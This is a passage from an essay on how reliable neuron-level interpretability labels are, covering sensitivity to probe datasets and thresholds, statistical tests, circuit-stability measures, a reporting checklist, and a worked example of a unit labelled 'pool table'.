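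Ramaswamy and colleagues endorse these fact sheets and advise developers of concept-based methods to add results from tests like their own, which include comparing probe datasets. Those results matter because a fact sheet alone might not reveal the problem. Sokol and Flach call a method stable if it gives the same explanation for the same inputs. Network dissection meets this standard because running it twice with the same settings gives the same labels, even if a slightly different threshold would change half of them. None of the sheet's 36 items mentions an activation threshold. A sheet also describes a method in general, while the probe dataset and threshold can change from one study to the next.

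*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a similar "explainability card" with a descriptive part and a quantitative part that measures the method's performance. The number of labels that change under other settings would fit well in the quantitative part.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and treats every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. The 2025 paper takes its title from an experiment that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper runs a similar experiment on a BERT network with random weights, and some combinations of the network's activations still correlate significantly with whether a film review is positive.

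The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. All four can happen to a unit label.

| Failure | Example for a unit label |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | the label changes when the labeller resamples the images |
| Misspecification | the best concept on the list still fits poorly |
| Non-identifiability | two different concepts fit equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | the author reads ten examples from one corpus and claims that the neuron detects their theme in all text |

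More data reduces estimation error but does not help choose between two concepts that fit equally well. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. For example, a unit's published label could be "bus or truck".

It also recommends comparing each result with what the same method finds when there is nothing to find. For network dissection, a labeller could shuffle the annotations among the images, search for the best concept again and repeat this 20 times. If the real IoU is higher than all 20 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. That is enough for one unit, but in a layer of 256 units about 12 would pass this test by chance, so labelling a whole layer requires more shuffles or a correction. Shuffling is also a weak test because even an untrained network responds to colours and edges, so a stricter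 comparison uses the same network with random weights.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested the stability of circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. They measured the similarity between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is IoU applied to sets of connections. Circuits from different resamples of the same data had an average index of 0.56. For one task, two different settings gave circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour about equally well but had an index of only 0.09.

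Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average index over at least 100 resamples, justify their settings and disclose when a finding appears only under some of them. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. The same standard can be applied to unit labels. Two single labels have an index of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so the average index is the share of pairs of resamples that agree. For network dissection, the resampling results described earlier imply a value between 0.63 and 0.79 on ResNet-50, which is below the minimum, and between 0.83 and 0.91 on ViT-B/16, which is above it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 0.8 has no theoretical basis, but reporting the average index is useful even without a minimum.

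### Cost and other objections

The most common objection to such reporting is the work it takes. Sokol and Flach admit that a complete fact sheet takes a lot of time, but point out that authors can fill it in gradually and others can contribute.

The computing time for a sensitivity check varies widely between labelling methods. CLIP-Dissect labels five layers of a ResNet-50 in 4 minutes, so 12 combinations of dataset and threshold would take less than an hour. Methods that search for logical formulas are much slower. La Rosa and colleagues reduced the time per unit from more than an hour to less than two minutes, but at two minutes per unit, 12 analyses of a 512-unit layer would still take more than eight days. Checking a random sample of 50 units would take 20 hours and estimate the share of labels that change, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

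A lack of annotated datasets is harder to overcome, because annotation is expensive. Users of Broden can split it into its ADE20k and Pascal images, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, and compare the labels. For chest X-rays or satellite images, there may be no second annotated dataset. In that case, the author can resample the only available dataset and limit the claim to images like the ones in it.

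Authors may also choose only alternatives that support their label. Steegen et al. concede that deciding which options are reasonable is subjective, but argue that presenting a single version is much more misleading. Readers still need a written summary when the data and code are public. Simmons and colleagues support sharing data, but argue that readers should not have to rerun an analysis to find out what its result depends on.

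These demands should not discourage exploration. Reading a unit's top examples is a good way to get ideas, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that only generates hypotheses. Simmons and colleagues also welcome exploratory research if authors describe it as such. The label "song titles" is fine in a researcher's notes, but it needs testing before anyone publishes it as a fact about BERT.

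### A checklist for authors

An author who publishes unit labels should report:

- the network, the layer and how the author selected the units
- the probe dataset and its size, the concept vocabulary, and how common each labelled concept is
- the activation threshold, both as a rule and as a value for each unit, or the number of examples read and the part of the activation range they came from
- the score and the acceptance cut-off, with the score of each label and of the runner-up
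- the reason for each choice, and any alternatives the author tried
- the share of labels that changed under another threshold, in resamples and, if possible, on another dataset
- the inputs to which the label applies, such as "bus, in street photographs".

The threshold's value for each unit is easy to leave out, but it lets readers see whether a new dataset barely activates the unit.

### When the choices are missing

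Readers can sometimes work out an unreported choice. The wording of a label may point to the dataset, since "autobus" is an ADE20k name and "tvmonitor" a Pascal name. The IoU also limits how strict the threshold can have been. If a concept covers a share c of the pixels and the label has an IoU of s, the mask must cover at least s × c of the pixels. For example, if "sky" covers 20% of the pixels and a unit is labeled "sky" with an IoU of 0.10, the mask covers at least 2% of the pixels, so the threshold must have been much looser than the top 0.5% of activations.

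If the dataset remains unknown, a reader should treat the label as a suggestion to test on new inputs. When some of the choices are known, the questions in the table help a reader judge how far to rely on the label. The answers are for unit 239, labeled "pool table" on ADE20k, in the scene classifier that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied.

| Question for the reader | Unit 239, "pool table" |
|---|---|
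| Do the probe images suit the network? | Partly. Both the images and the network's training data show scenes, but retraining the final layer on ADE20k recovered only 75.7% of the network's predictions. |
| How strict was the threshold? | Probably the top 0.5%. The description of the experiment names the code and the 0.04 cut-off but no quantile. |
| How good is the match? | Weak. The IoU is 0.069. If the mask and the pool tables cover equal areas, 87% of each lies outside the overlap. |
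| How close was the runner-up? | Unknown. "Horse" scored 0.011 on the same images. |
| Do unrelated units share the label? | Yes. Seven units have it on ADE20k, and they have seven different labels on Pascal. |
| Does the label survive other choices? | Not a change of dataset. On Pascal, the label is "horse", with an IoU of 0.171. There are no results for other thresholds or for resamples. |
| Does the claim fit the test? | "Best match on ADE20k" does. "Pool table detector" does not. |

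"Horse" is the better candidate because its score is more than twice as high, but it still needs testing. Someone with access to the network could compare the unit's activations on photographs of horses, empty fields and pool tables. Until that is done, a careful reader would not use either label to explain one of the network's decisions.
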